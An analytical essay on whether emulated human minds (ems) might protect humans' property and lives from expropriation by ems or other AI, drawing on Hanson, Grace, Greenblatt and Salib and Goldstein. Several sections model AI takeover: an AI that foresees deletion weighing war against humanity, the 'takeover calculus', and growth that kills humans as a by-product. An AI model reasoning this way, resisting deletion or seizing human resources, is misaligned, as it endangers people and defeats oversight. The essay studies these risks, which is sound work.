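# Emulated human minds as protection against AI taking human resources

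## What ems are and why they might protect humans

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet done this for a human. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a copy an *em*, and he has argued that a world full of ems might leave ordinary people alive and still owning their property. His argument was about what ems would do to humans. Much less has been written about a natural extension of it, which is that if ems had their own reasons to protect human lives and property, they might also make it harder for other kinds of AI to take them.

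An em differs from a chatbot that imitates someone. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a person's diary and then asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would find the memory itself, or report that there was none. (The same report reserves the phrase "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the target brain's neurons.) The difference between emulation and imitation matters here because the hope that ems would protect humans depends on what they would inherit from people, including their attachments and their habits of dealing with one another. An imitation might talk like a person without having these traits.

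An em's *original* is the biological human whose brain engineers scanned to make it. Most of this literature assumes that an em starts with its original's traits and that its own experiences shape it from then on, and *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. All the ems copied from one original form a *clan*. A *non-em AI* is any AI system that was not made by copying a human brain, which includes every AI system in use today.

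Ems can also run faster or slower than a human brain, so their *subjective time*, the time they experience, can differ from calendar time. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences nearly three years in one calendar day.

### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's scenario starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. He worked out the effect on wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which uses the older word "upload". A lender might offer an em who is a contract lawyer a loan for the hardware to run a copy of her. The copy would need no childhood or law school. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living after repaying the loan. The copy can then accept the same offer, and so on, until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest level at which any such lawyer would still agree. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that lawyer. Even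 if most ems refused to reason this way, a few willing ones would be enough to lower the wage for everyone.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society built on this mechanism. Once about 1,000 humans have become originals and engineers have about 1,000 useful small adjustments to em minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and its supporting utilities. He expects most of the wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In an interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. On either figure, a small number of personalities would make up most of the population.

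The typical em in this world runs at 1,000 times human speed, so a signal delay too short for a human to notice is an annoying pause for an em. Hanson calculates that such ems must therefore be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, so they crowd into a few very dense cities. Biological humans live elsewhere. They can no longer earn wages, because an em does nearly any job more cheaply, and they live on what they own.

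Hanson expects the human share of the world's wealth to fall while the total amount humans own rises fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy doubles every month, the rate Hanson adopts for his scenario, and that humans go from owning all of it to owning 1% after a year. Twelve doublings multiply the economy by 4,096, so that 1% is worth about 41 times what humans started with. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, finds monthly doubling far-fetched and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present annual growth rate. If growth were slower, the human share would presumably shrink more slowly too, but humans would still come to own more than they contribute, because wages would still collapse.

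Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much control this ownership gives humans. In his 2016 review of the book for Econlib, Caplan objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginal. He argues that people who hold most of the financial assets are "ultimately in charge", in the way that shareholders are in charge of a firm's workers. Replying to a reader under the review, Hanson asks how much control stockholders really have over public firms today. I think Hanson's position is stronger, because owners control their property only as long as the people who do the work, guard the buildings and staff the courts honour their titles, and in Hanson's world those people are ems.

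### Why growth alone could be dangerous

Ems or other AI systems could harm humans without hating them. A fast-growing economy needs sites for its machines, energy to run them and matter to build more, and humans own or live on much of what is nearest. *Resource expansion* is the growth of an AI-run or em-run economy into those resources. Hanson told Klein that ems would leave the Earth outside their cities to humans "at least for a while", but at his growth rates that could be a short time. One reader of his blog took the world's cement output, about 2 billion tons a year, as a stand-in for industrial capacity and doubled it every month. By that rough estimate, ems could surround the sun with solar collectors in about two years.

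Ryan Greenblatt discusses the same danger for non-em AI in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He considers a scenario in which AI systems with goals their developers never intended have seized effectively all power. If nothing motivates them to keep humans alive, he expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industry. For example, the AI systems might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. But he guesses that sparing people would slow their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. He still puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, given a takeover, at around 25%, and he warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

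Part of that 25% comes from cases where AI systems are locked in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, so each might find that sparing humans would take up a substantial part of its resources. The same worry applies to Hanson's ems, which compete fiercely on thin margins, although Greenblatt does not extend it to them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively while factories spread. He argues that humans would fight back, and so he expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. If he is right, a stronger party has to deal with human resistance before it expands, and allies who add to that resistance become more valuable.

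### Humans as the retirees of the em world

Hanson's reason for hope is a comparison with retired people. Biological humans owned everything from which the em economy grew, so as a group they could enter the new era with land, shares, bonds and patents, and live on them as pensioners do. Working people today could overpower the retired and divide up their savings. They don't, and in a passage that Econlib reproduces in Caplan's review, Hanson gives two partial explanations: the theft would threaten the legal, financial and political order on which everyone relies, and working people have many direct social ties to retirees. He infers that ems "may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans". (*Expropriation* means taking people's property without their consent, whether by force or by changing the law.)

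The inference requires that ems rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely interlocked ones, and that they keep many direct social ties to humans. Interlocked institutions could restrain an em that cares nothing for people, if robbing humans would endanger its own contracts and savings. Social ties could restrain an em that has nothing to lose, if it cares what happens to the humans it knows. One condition can hold without the other. For example, an em might trade daily on a stock exchange that humans also use but never have met a human. Hanson states the two conditions together and does not say how much protection would remain if only one held.

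Hanson acknowledges a gap in the comparison, since workers expect to retire one day but no em expects to become a biological human. His answer is that ems retire too. An em's mind grows inflexible with experience, so after one or a few subjective centuries it can no longer compete with younger ems and moves to a slower, cheaper speed. It then depends, as humans do, on savings and on the good order of a society that no longer needs its work. Working ems who robbed slow owners in general would be robbing their own future selves. However, they might pass a law that takes from biological humans and spares retired ems. The hope that ems would protect humans depends in large part on whether such a law would frighten retired ems.

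Hanson made this argument before the book, in 1994, when he asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. His answer was partly that short people could not be sure who would be next, and partly that some of their best friends are tall. He observed that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and listed neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities ruled by others, and slaves. He therefore advised against banishing ems to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. On this view, people could promote or undermine the conditions that protect humans before ems become powerful. The advice is in some tension with his later forecast, in which ems and humans live far apart even though nobody ordered it.

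Critics have taken the comparison to promise more than Hanson meant. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a commentary from Scientific American's former blog network, objects that very clever ems "should figure out a way" to take all the humans' income. They might, but the commentary doesn't explain why they would want to break the institutions they use themselves. Caplan objects more specifically that a small risk in each em generation adds up quickly when so many generations fit into one human year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry" and that he could offer few guarantees. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time and says he knows little about what comes after it.

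### From restraint to alliance

The retiree passage is only about ems not robbing humans themselves. To protect humans from a third party, ems would have to give something up to stop someone else. Politics might lead them to do this. Hanson expects that shifting coalitions of em clans may dominate the politics of em firms and cities. A clan that is short of allies could find humans with large holdings useful as partners, and might defend their property in return. Hanson's account covers only coalitions among clans, so including humans is an extension of it, and the clans that want human partners might not win.

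Hanson's own writing offers little support for the extension to other AI systems. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he adds that a similar argument applies to AI systems "capable of wanting to revolt". He means that integration might keep them peaceful too. He does not claim there that ems would police them.

The question is also missing from Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023), a very long list of questions that affect people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, asks whether people might find a way to upload humans, either as the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level ability or more) or with AGIs doing the work. In the latter case, he asks, "Would those uploads then be competitive or meaningful?" Elsewhere he asks whether humans could survive by benefiting from the property rights and rule of law that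 AGIs use among themselves, and how likely such arrangements are to hold for humans, "rather than the AGIs cutting us out". Together, these questions come close to the one at issue here, but Mowshowitz does not connect them.

### Three balances of power

How much ems could do for humans depends first on how strong they are, and the possibilities fall into three broad situations.

Ems may be the strongest party, which is the situation Hanson wrote about. He assumes that when ems arrive, non-em AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability, and that the em economy will double many times before human-level AI software appears. In that case, humans mainly have ems to fear, and the two conditions in the retiree passage are directly relevant to human safety.

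Ems and non-em AI may be comparable in power, in which case the side ems take could decide whether a takeover succeeds. A non-em AI considering whether to seize human property has to make a *takeover calculus*, comparing what it would gain and risk by taking control with what it gets by leaving others their share. Ems raise the risk if they would fight for the common legal order and lower it if they would accept half the spoils.

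Non-em AI may be far stronger than ems and humans together. In that case ems could be victims too, and their goodwill towards humans would do little to protect them unless ems could still harm the AI's interests or give it a reason to hold back. Emulation might even work against people who want to keep their bodies and their land. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive only as emulations might take about a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources, far less than preserving the Earth would, so an AI that cared only slightly about sparing humanity could scan everyone and take the planet.

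Hanson's scenario and Greenblatt's notes barely cover the middle of this range, where ems and other AI systems are near equals and an alliance with ems could matter most to humans. Hanson assumes that non-em AI is weak, and Greenblatt excludes from his definition of takeover any outcome in which ems hold an appreciable share of power.

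## When shared law makes it costly to take what humans own

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has written about whether law could restrain powerful machines, starts from the idea that a stronger party will take someone's property when its value to the taker, minus what it would lose by seizing it, exceeds what the owner would otherwise produce. By this test, humans are fairly safe while their work is valuable, but they are in danger once a machine can immediately replace them and make much better use of the same resources. Grace thinks this could happen soon after machines overtake people.

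Grace had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as clever as they were. She changed her mind somewhat, because that expectation fits one powerful machine facing one person, and a society of machines works differently. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants and everyone keeps suffering losses from the fighting. Grace uses "law" to mean a standing commitment by the members of a very large group to side with the victim of any smaller attack, so a strong thief faces a stronger group. Human weakness doesn't matter much as long as enough of the powerful keep this commitment and no single party is stronger than all the rest together.

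Grace thinks the commitment is stable for reasons that apply to machines as well as people. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before word gets out, and each recruit has a reason to report the plot, since keeping quiet about it is risky too. If the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just shown it will rob its weaker members. She also suspects that compassion and conformity help to keep the peace today, and machines might have neither. Ems would have both, at least to begin with, so her argument should hold somewhat better for them than for the machines she had in mind. (Conformity is a mixed blessing, as she notes, because conformists also follow faster once a majority has turned.)

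### Law before values

Grace was responding to Hanson, who holds that good law matters more than giving machines good values. When Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status. Two dozen experts at a workshop would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, and he compared choosing robots to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for people they like, low prices, demand for their skills and little crime, and wouldn't consult a survey of what the locals value. Someone who emigrates to retire cares less about demand for their skills but still needs protection from thieves, and humans will be in that position once machines are vastly more capable.

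The argument is that machines will have property and disputes of their own, so they will need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law also protects humans, a machine that breaks it to rob a human weakens the rules that protect its own property. Hanson grants that values matter a little. For example, you have some reason to dislike newcomers who crowd your hiking trails. But he expects such effects to be small compared with peace and productivity. They may be larger than he expects, because machines expanding their use of resources would crowd humans on a huge scale, and machines that want the land and energy humans live on have much more to gain from breaking the law than a rival hiker does.

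In a separate post, Grace agreed that law would and should get more attention than values, although she thought shared values would be better in principle. A world economy devoted to pleasing you would do more for you than one that merely traded with you. But outsiders can't check an AI's values. Its behaviour is poor evidence of its goals, because it is hard to predict how a cleverer mind would pursue a given goal. It is much easier to see whether the AI has kept a simple rule. Everyone except the programmer also has to trust the programmer's competence and good faith, which people often overlook when they talk about how "we" should give AI the right values. Governments already deal with companies by making rules. An inspector can find out, with effort, whether a firm gave its workers their toilet breaks, but has almost no hope of finding out whether its policy on breaks is the best one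 by everybody's values. Grace makes an exception for an AI that takes control of everything almost immediately, because then only the programmer has any influence and values matter most.

This reasoning applies less well to ems, because an em's values are easier to know than those of a machine that engineers built from scratch. People who knew the original person can talk to the em and compare. But engineers may have adjusted the em, and its own experience will have changed it. Nobody knows how that person would behave as a clan of a million copies with power over other people's property, so rules that outsiders can check would still be worth having.

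### What the legal order has to be worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of ems could take human property worth 100 to them. They would use up 10 in force and lose 5 in trade with the owners. On Grace's simple test they gain 85, so they take it. But if the seizure also damages the legal order that protects the ems' own property, they would be worse off overall if they lost more than 85 from that damage.

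The damage deters the taker only if the taker bears it. If a single mining clan seizes the 100 and makes every em's property a little less secure, at a total cost of 200, but bears only 2 of that cost itself, it is still 83 ahead. The other ems bear the remaining 198, so they have a reason to punish the clan even if they care nothing for humans, and a fine of more than 83 would deter it. Hanson's argument is most convincing for this kind of ordinary policing.

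If all ems act together, nobody is left to fine them, so they hold back only if weaker property rights would cost them more than 85 in total. Suppose the 100 is everything humans own. If that is half the world's wealth, ems own another 100 and would have to lose 85% of it to be deterred. If it is 1%, ems own 9,900, and a loss of about 0.9% is enough. The fall in the human share that Hanson predicts would therefore partly protect humans, because ems would gain less from robbing them relative to what they would risk. The protection would be weaker if human property were worth far more to ems than its market price. For example, a single company could buy a farm to build a power station on it, but if ems tried to buy all farmland at once, the price might rise steeply.

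### Ties that raise the cost, and some that lower it

Shared courts are the most direct deterrent to expropriation. If one land registry and one set of judges settle every title, litigants can cite a ruling that voids human titles to challenge other titles, including those held by ems. Ems would lose very little by closing courts that served only humans.

Joint ownership helps when ems and humans hold assets through the same funds and firms and their claims are hard to separate. It helps much less if a company's register lists which shares belong to humans, since cancelling those shares would make the em shareholders richer. Some evidence suggests that shared financial stakes change attitudes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, Virginia Law Review) cites a randomised trial in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks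 became more likely to vote for peace. But voting for peace is a much easier test than leaving valuable property alone when you could take all of it.

Debts can also give ems a reason either to protect human property or to take it. An em bank that has lent money against a human's land loses its security if another em takes the land. An em that owes money to a human gains if the debt disappears, and many ems could owe humans money if humans finance the loans that pay for copies. These debtors might hold back because they will want to borrow again for the next copy, and lenders will be wary of borrowers who have just repudiated their debts to a whole class of creditors.

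Pensions for retired ems may matter most, because retired ems, like humans, need a rule that lets owners keep their property even if they don't work. If em pension funds held the same assets as human ones, in the same legal form, lawmakers would find it hard to write a law that emptied one without emptying the other.

### When a majority changes the law

All these ties restrain thieves more than they restrain lawmakers. A majority that wants human property can take it legally by taxing bodies, limiting how much land a biological human may hold, or reserving the ownership of power stations for ems. The courts and the police would then enforce the taking. Grace counts a statute permitting theft from a minority as a breach of law, but her definition would not stop the majority from passing one. Who would control such a majority is a question about em politics, but a narrower question is whether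 the majority would harm itself by taking human property.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure property without the vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Humans who live on dividends in an em economy may be less protected because, unlike a foreign firm with something to sell, they may have little business to withdraw.

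Grace expects members of a plundering majority to fear that they will be next, but this fear may be too weak to stop them. Suppose there are four equally strong groups that own 100 each, and three of them rob the fourth. The three now have about 133 each. The precedent then leads two of them to rob the third, with each equally likely to be the victim. Each therefore has a two-thirds chance of ending with 200 and a one-third chance of ending with nothing, which is still 133 on average. A group that cared only about its average wealth would join the first robbery even if it foresaw the second. For the fear to deter anyone, either robbery must also destroy wealth, for instance because owners stop lending and spend money on guards, or losing everything must harm a group much more than doubling its wealth would help it. Both conditions are plausible for ems, because they rely on credit and an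 em with no money can't pay for the hardware it runs on.

Even when expropriation destroys a lot of wealth, the people who decide on it may not suffer the losses. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant couldn't recover it once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The country lost much of its commercial class. But the Inquisition was largely autonomous and used the assets to find more victims, and neither the king nor the nobility could do much to stop it. An em faction that controlled the courts might be just as hard to stop.

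Fear of setting a precedent also doesn't deter people who are sure it will never be used against them. Grace pointed out that if one obvious boundary divides a society, people on the stronger side expect each other to join an attack, which makes the attack easier to organise. They can also treat it as a special case that nobody will repeat, because no other boundary is as clear. She thought humans would therefore be safer among a wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, and that it would be terrible to give humans and machines separate laws.

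Few distinctions are easier to write into a statute than the one between a mind in a body and a mind on a computer, even though an em remembers a human childhood and may have living relatives. If non-em AI held the majority, it might group ems with humans as minds that came from a human brain, and ems would then have the same reason as humans to resist.

Hanson answers the worry about precedent by pointing out that ems retire too. How far this helps depends on the excuse for taking human property. A law that dispossesses humans because they do no useful work would alarm every em who hopes to retire. But a retired em running slowly needs only a little hardware, so very few ems would be alarmed by a law that dispossesses humans because their bodies need farmland, clean air and a great deal of energy. Unfortunately, resource expansion gives ems a motive for this second kind of law. Humans would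 probably be safer holding the bonds and fund shares that retired ems hold than holding large estates, although they would still need somewhere to live.

Non-em AI might have a similar reason for restraint, because newer systems make older ones obsolete. But this reason applies only to a system that expects to keep owning things after a better one replaces it, and AI companies today withdraw their old models.

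### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose trade between humans and AI as a source of safety. They write about AI systems in general and do not model ems. They are concerned with AIs that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and are strong enough that a war with humanity would be risky for both sides. Under present law such an AI is a company's property, and the company has strong reasons to delete or retrain it if it pursues its own goals. The AI can foresee this. In their model, each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's listed first.

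| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma when each chooses whether to attack or ignore the other. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. The numbers reflect assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives, that war destroys a lot and that attacking is better than having to defend.

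Giving the AI a right not to be deleted doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 if it obeys and they get 3,500. It obeys, because rebellion would bring it only 1,000. But this bargain depends on how much a one-sided attack is worth. If it were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to secure obedience, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. Even when a bargain is workable, the AI has reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring a right that costs them money.

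Contracts are more promising because both sides gain. For example, a seller has goods she values at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without courts, each would do better by cheating, so they trade only if courts make cheats pay. Humans and AIs couldn't use a contract to rule out war, since the winner would control the courts, or there might be nobody left to sue. But they could enforce a trade of computing power for a vaccine, and then further trades. If each trade brings each side 3, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized. The AI would also need the right to own property and to sue for damage, because otherwise people could take what it had earned.

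The 1,667 figure leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more rounds. With their numbers, this holds only for very patient players. If each round's gain is worth 0.1% less than the previous round's, even an endless series of rounds is worth only 3,000 today, so attacking for 5,000 is better.

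Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even patient players may not keep the peace. The new game is a *stag hunt*, in which cooperation is best for both sides but each should attack if it expects the other to. Given the payoffs, a player who expects 1,667 rounds of trade should cooperate only if it puts the chance of an attack below about one in a thousand, but if it expects 2,000 rounds, which are worth 6,000, any chance below one half is low enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early. While AI is still weak, humans could profit by dominating it, so giving that up would be good evidence that they intend to cooperate.

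Because war destroys resources, both sides have a further reason to bargain. In another of the article's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would therefore expect 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. If humans had only a 5% chance of winning, they would expect 4% from a war and their opponents 76%, so both sides would still prefer a peaceful split that left humans with between 4% and 24%.

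The argument from trade holds only while humans still have something to sell. Trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources reach whoever values them most. After that, peace depends on humans selling their labour. Salib and Goldstein think this labour could stay valuable even if AI does every job better. They compare the AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes. She could do them herself in half an hour, but that time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live.

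An AI that is short of energy would have the opposite incentive, since humans use energy and would do less with it than the AI would. It would do better, in the article's words, to "let humans starve in the dark". An AI that could win a war without losses and had no use for human work would also have no reason to avoid one. Cooperation in this model also depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last, so an AI that could foresee when human labour will lose its value might attack well before then.

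In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi makes a related proposal to give AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts and own any kind of property, including stocks, land and bonds. He says his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's because they envision AIs that still want to employ humans. A proposal that doesn't depend on human jobs needs another reason for AIs to respect human property. Hanson's point that machines need a law among themselves could be that reason.

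### If the AI systems are ems

Humans in Hanson's scenario can no longer sell their labour, which removes the main long-term reason for peace in the trade model. Most of the remaining gains from trade are among ems, so Hanson's argument might hold where the argument from trade fails. Ems who robbed humans would lose no workers they needed, but they might damage the courts and credit markets they use to deal with each other.

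This protection depends on there being many ems with different interests. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as one player and argue that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. Such a decision-maker would not need law to settle disputes among its copies, so it would lose little by breaking the law that protects humans. A single em clan could come close to this. The thousand or so clans that Hanson expects would be business rivals and would need judges to settle their disputes.

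An em's legal status matters too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI has nothing to lose from lawlessness because its owner can already delete it. An em would be in the same position if courts treated it as software owned by the company that scanned the brain. The model is not about ems, but it gives some support to Hanson's advice against treating them as property.

Copying is harder to reconcile with the trade model. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves and the right to reproduce. They oppose reproduction because AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over and coordinate with their copies. They also suggest that denying such rights to AIs might not be wrong, even though denying them to humans would be. That is harder to argue for ems, who are people who remember having had these rights. Hanson's em economy also depends on copying, so denying ems the right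 to reproduce would prevent much of the growth he predicts.

Ems could still be useful to humans in dealings with non-em AI, because ems might have work to sell when humans don't. In the earlier example, the taker lost only 5 in trade. If the taker were a non-em AI, and ems refused to trade with it after it robbed humans, its trade loss would also include everything it had hoped to buy from ems. If that loss exceeded 90, the AI would be worse off for robbing humans, even if the robbery did no damage to the legal order.

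But the comparison with the lawyer and the accountant fits ems poorly. Humans might keep their jobs during a chip shortage because they don't run on chips, whereas ems do. An AI that needed more computing power might prefer to take the ems' hardware and do the work itself.

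## Social ties between ems and biological humans

An em might refuse to rob its own mother even if it would lose nothing from the courts collapsing. Hanson's hope that social ties would restrain ems depends on such refusals, and people do often sacrifice more for their relatives than they gain.

### From a memory to a costly act

Suppose a company scans the brain of an engineer. Her em starts with all her memories, including those of her mother and friends. In a talk, Hanson remarks that you would have to convince the em that it was the emulation, because it would remember being the human a moment earlier. The em keeps phoning its mother. Later it hears of a plan to take the land around her town for power stations, and it gives up money or risks its job to oppose it. The tie protects the mother only if the em stays in touch and then makes such a sacrifice, and it might not do either.

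The most secure part of the argument is that ems would remember their ties to humans, since an emulation without those memories would be a poor one. But some originals have no close family, and others would rather forget theirs. Employers may also prefer ems with few attachments. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argues that owners treated domestic slaves better because most people feel more sympathy for those they see every day. Overseers also saw field slaves every day, but owners had chosen them for their lack of sympathy. A firm that wanted to clear inhabited land could likewise choose ems with little sympathy for humans.

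Contact is harder to keep up, especially once an em is copied. If the mother spent an hour a day with a clan of a million copies of her daughter, each copy would get about 1.3 seconds a year. The clan could appoint a few copies to stay in touch and pass on news, but the rest would know her only from memory and those reports. Hanson told Klein that most ems would be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire, so most would have no time for her anyway.

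The tie also depends on whether the engineer survives the scan. If she does, her mother still has her daughter and may feel no need for the em. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang et al., 2024) treats a scan that destroys the brain as the most likely kind at present. After such a scan, the em would be all the mother had left of her daughter. That could strengthen the tie on both sides or make the em a painful reminder.

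An em would probably hear of a threat before the humans did, because it lives where the decisions happen. At 1,000 times human speed, ems could debate a law for six subjective weeks and pass it within one calendar hour, leaving human relatives no time to ask for help. But the em might not recognise the threat. A plan to take the land around its mother's town is easier to recognise as a threat to her than ten thousand separate building permits that together make the region too hot to farm, because nobody who signs a permit is attacking anyone.

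Helping humans also requires the em to give something up. With wages barely above hardware costs, an em that loses its job for protesting may soon be unable to pay for the hardware it runs on. Refusing to join a robbery takes less sacrifice than stopping it, and moving one's own mother somewhere safe may take less than protecting the town. But clans could spread the cost better than human families can. If a million copies of the engineer each gave up one hour's pay, they could hire a lawyer at the same wage for about 500 working years.

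Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of ems remember someone they would want to protect, and 10% of those have kept in touch with that person. Half of the ems in touch hear of the threat in time, and a fifth of those who hear would make serious sacrifices to oppose it. Then 0.9% of all ems would resist. They might not be spread evenly across the population, because copies of one person have similar temperaments and share many memories. If there were 300 equally large clans of copies, two or three whole clans might resist while the others did nothing.

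### How many people the ties reach

Suppose there are 300 originals, in line with Hanson's forecast, and each knew 150 people well enough to care what happened to them. Both numbers are illustrative. If no two originals had a friend in common, 45,000 people would have a direct tie to a clan, or about 0.0006% of a world population of 8 billion. If each of those people also has 150 contacts, at most 6.75 million people are friends of someone an em remembers, which is less than 0.1% of humanity. The real numbers would be lower, because highly productive people tend to know each other. With 1,000 originals, at most 22.5 million people, or about 0.3%, would be friends of someone an em remembers.

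Copying ems does not widen this circle. A clan that grows from a thousand members to a billion still remembers the same 150 people, so only those people gain potential protectors.

Ems could therefore rob humanity without harming anyone they know. Suppose they pass a law that takes all human land but exempts the 45,000 people with direct ties to them. If those people own an average share of the land, the exemption reduces what the ems take by 0.0006%. Even if they own a thousand times the average, the reduction is less than 0.6%. Ties to particular people give ems a reason to spare everyone only when identifying and exempting only those people is impossible or too expensive.

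The result is very different if a billion people have an em. If contacts were spread evenly across the world, the average person would know about 19 people with an em, and only about 16 people on Earth would know none. An exemption for friends and relatives would then cover nearly everybody, so there would be little reason to pass the law. But people mostly know others from their own country and class. If the billion lived mainly in rich countries, billions of people elsewhere might still have no tie to any em. Even in this world, the most productive clans could make up most of the em population and earn most of the wages, leaving the ems of ordinary families, one per family, with little influence.

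Ems might also care about people they have never met. Caplan thinks sympathy has a huge influence on society, even between strangers. He believes the United States wouldn't invade and enslave Canada even if it could do so profitably, and that few Americans would even consider it. If he is right about people, ems copied from people should start out with the same scruples, which would protect far more than 45,000 humans. These scruples are probably weaker than love for a parent, and nobody knows whether they would survive competition between ems who have them and ems who don't.

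### What speed does to a relationship

For an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed, one calendar month is about 83 subjective years. If its mother phones every Sunday, it waits 19 years between calls. If she stops for ten seconds to remember a name, it waits almost three hours. After a month, the mother would feel that her daughter had left only last month, but the em would have spent more years among colleagues who run at its speed than her daughter had lived before the scan. It might remember its mother about as well as a very old person remembers a primary school teacher.

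One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias, drawing on the sociology of Émile Durkheim, expected solidarity between ems and humans to depend on whether they took part in the same everyday rituals. The reader thought that humans would dehumanise ems if they treated them as outsiders in these rituals. Another reader asked whether the difference in speed would be a severe obstacle to such rituals. A family dinner that lasts an hour for the humans would last about six weeks for a fast em.

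The em could slow to human speed for dinner. This needs little hardware, but the em's colleagues would live through those six weeks without it, and few employees can be away that often. It could instead make a copy that stays with the family and always runs at human speed. This copy would keep its affection for its mother, but the fast copies, who do most of the work and probably have more power, would still drift away from her.

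A clan that had stored the original scan could also start a new copy from it at any time. That copy would feel as if it had just left its family. It might advocate passionately for them, but it would know nothing of the em world and might have little influence there.

Hanson expects ems to run at a wide range of speeds, and an em that sells things to humans, nurses them or represents them in court has to work at close to human speed. These ems could form new ties that don't depend on the original human's memories. If each came to know 150 humans, about 53 million ems could give everyone in the world a tie to an em. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, running them all would cost no more than running about 53,000 typical ems. Humans as a group would be rich enough to pay for such services, so working relationships might connect far more people to ems than family memories do.

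Retired ems would also be slow, so they could talk with biological humans at the same pace. An em that retired after a subjective century of work could go home to its mother five weeks after it left. Hanson told Klein that both humans and retired ems will care greatly about what comes after the em era. But if fast ems wanted to take property from both groups, they could decide and act before any slow em had heard of it.

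### Would humans treat ems as kin?

Ties also depend on how humans treat ems. An em whose family won't speak to it has less reason to protect them, and an em with the legal status of equipment may resent humans in general.

Caplan thinks sympathy keeps Americans from enslaving Canadians, but he doesn't expect it to keep humans from enslaving ems. In 2016 he predicted that people would treat ems worse than other mammals and more like videogame characters, because people care so much whether something is an animal or a machine. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone who looks human is a machine inside. A reader replied that fiction is very weak evidence, and offered a short story in which a character is wracked with guilt after hurting a robot that could shriek and bleed. In another exchange, Caplan concluded that legal systems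 wouldn't see ems as human because most people wouldn't.

In July 2017 Hanson answered with a study and a bet. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports the study, in which 2,040 people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. A score called Experience, which covers capacities such as hunger, fear and joy, accounted for 88% of the variance. A second score, Agency, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control, accounted for another 8%. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its Experience score but only 0.26 with its Agency score.

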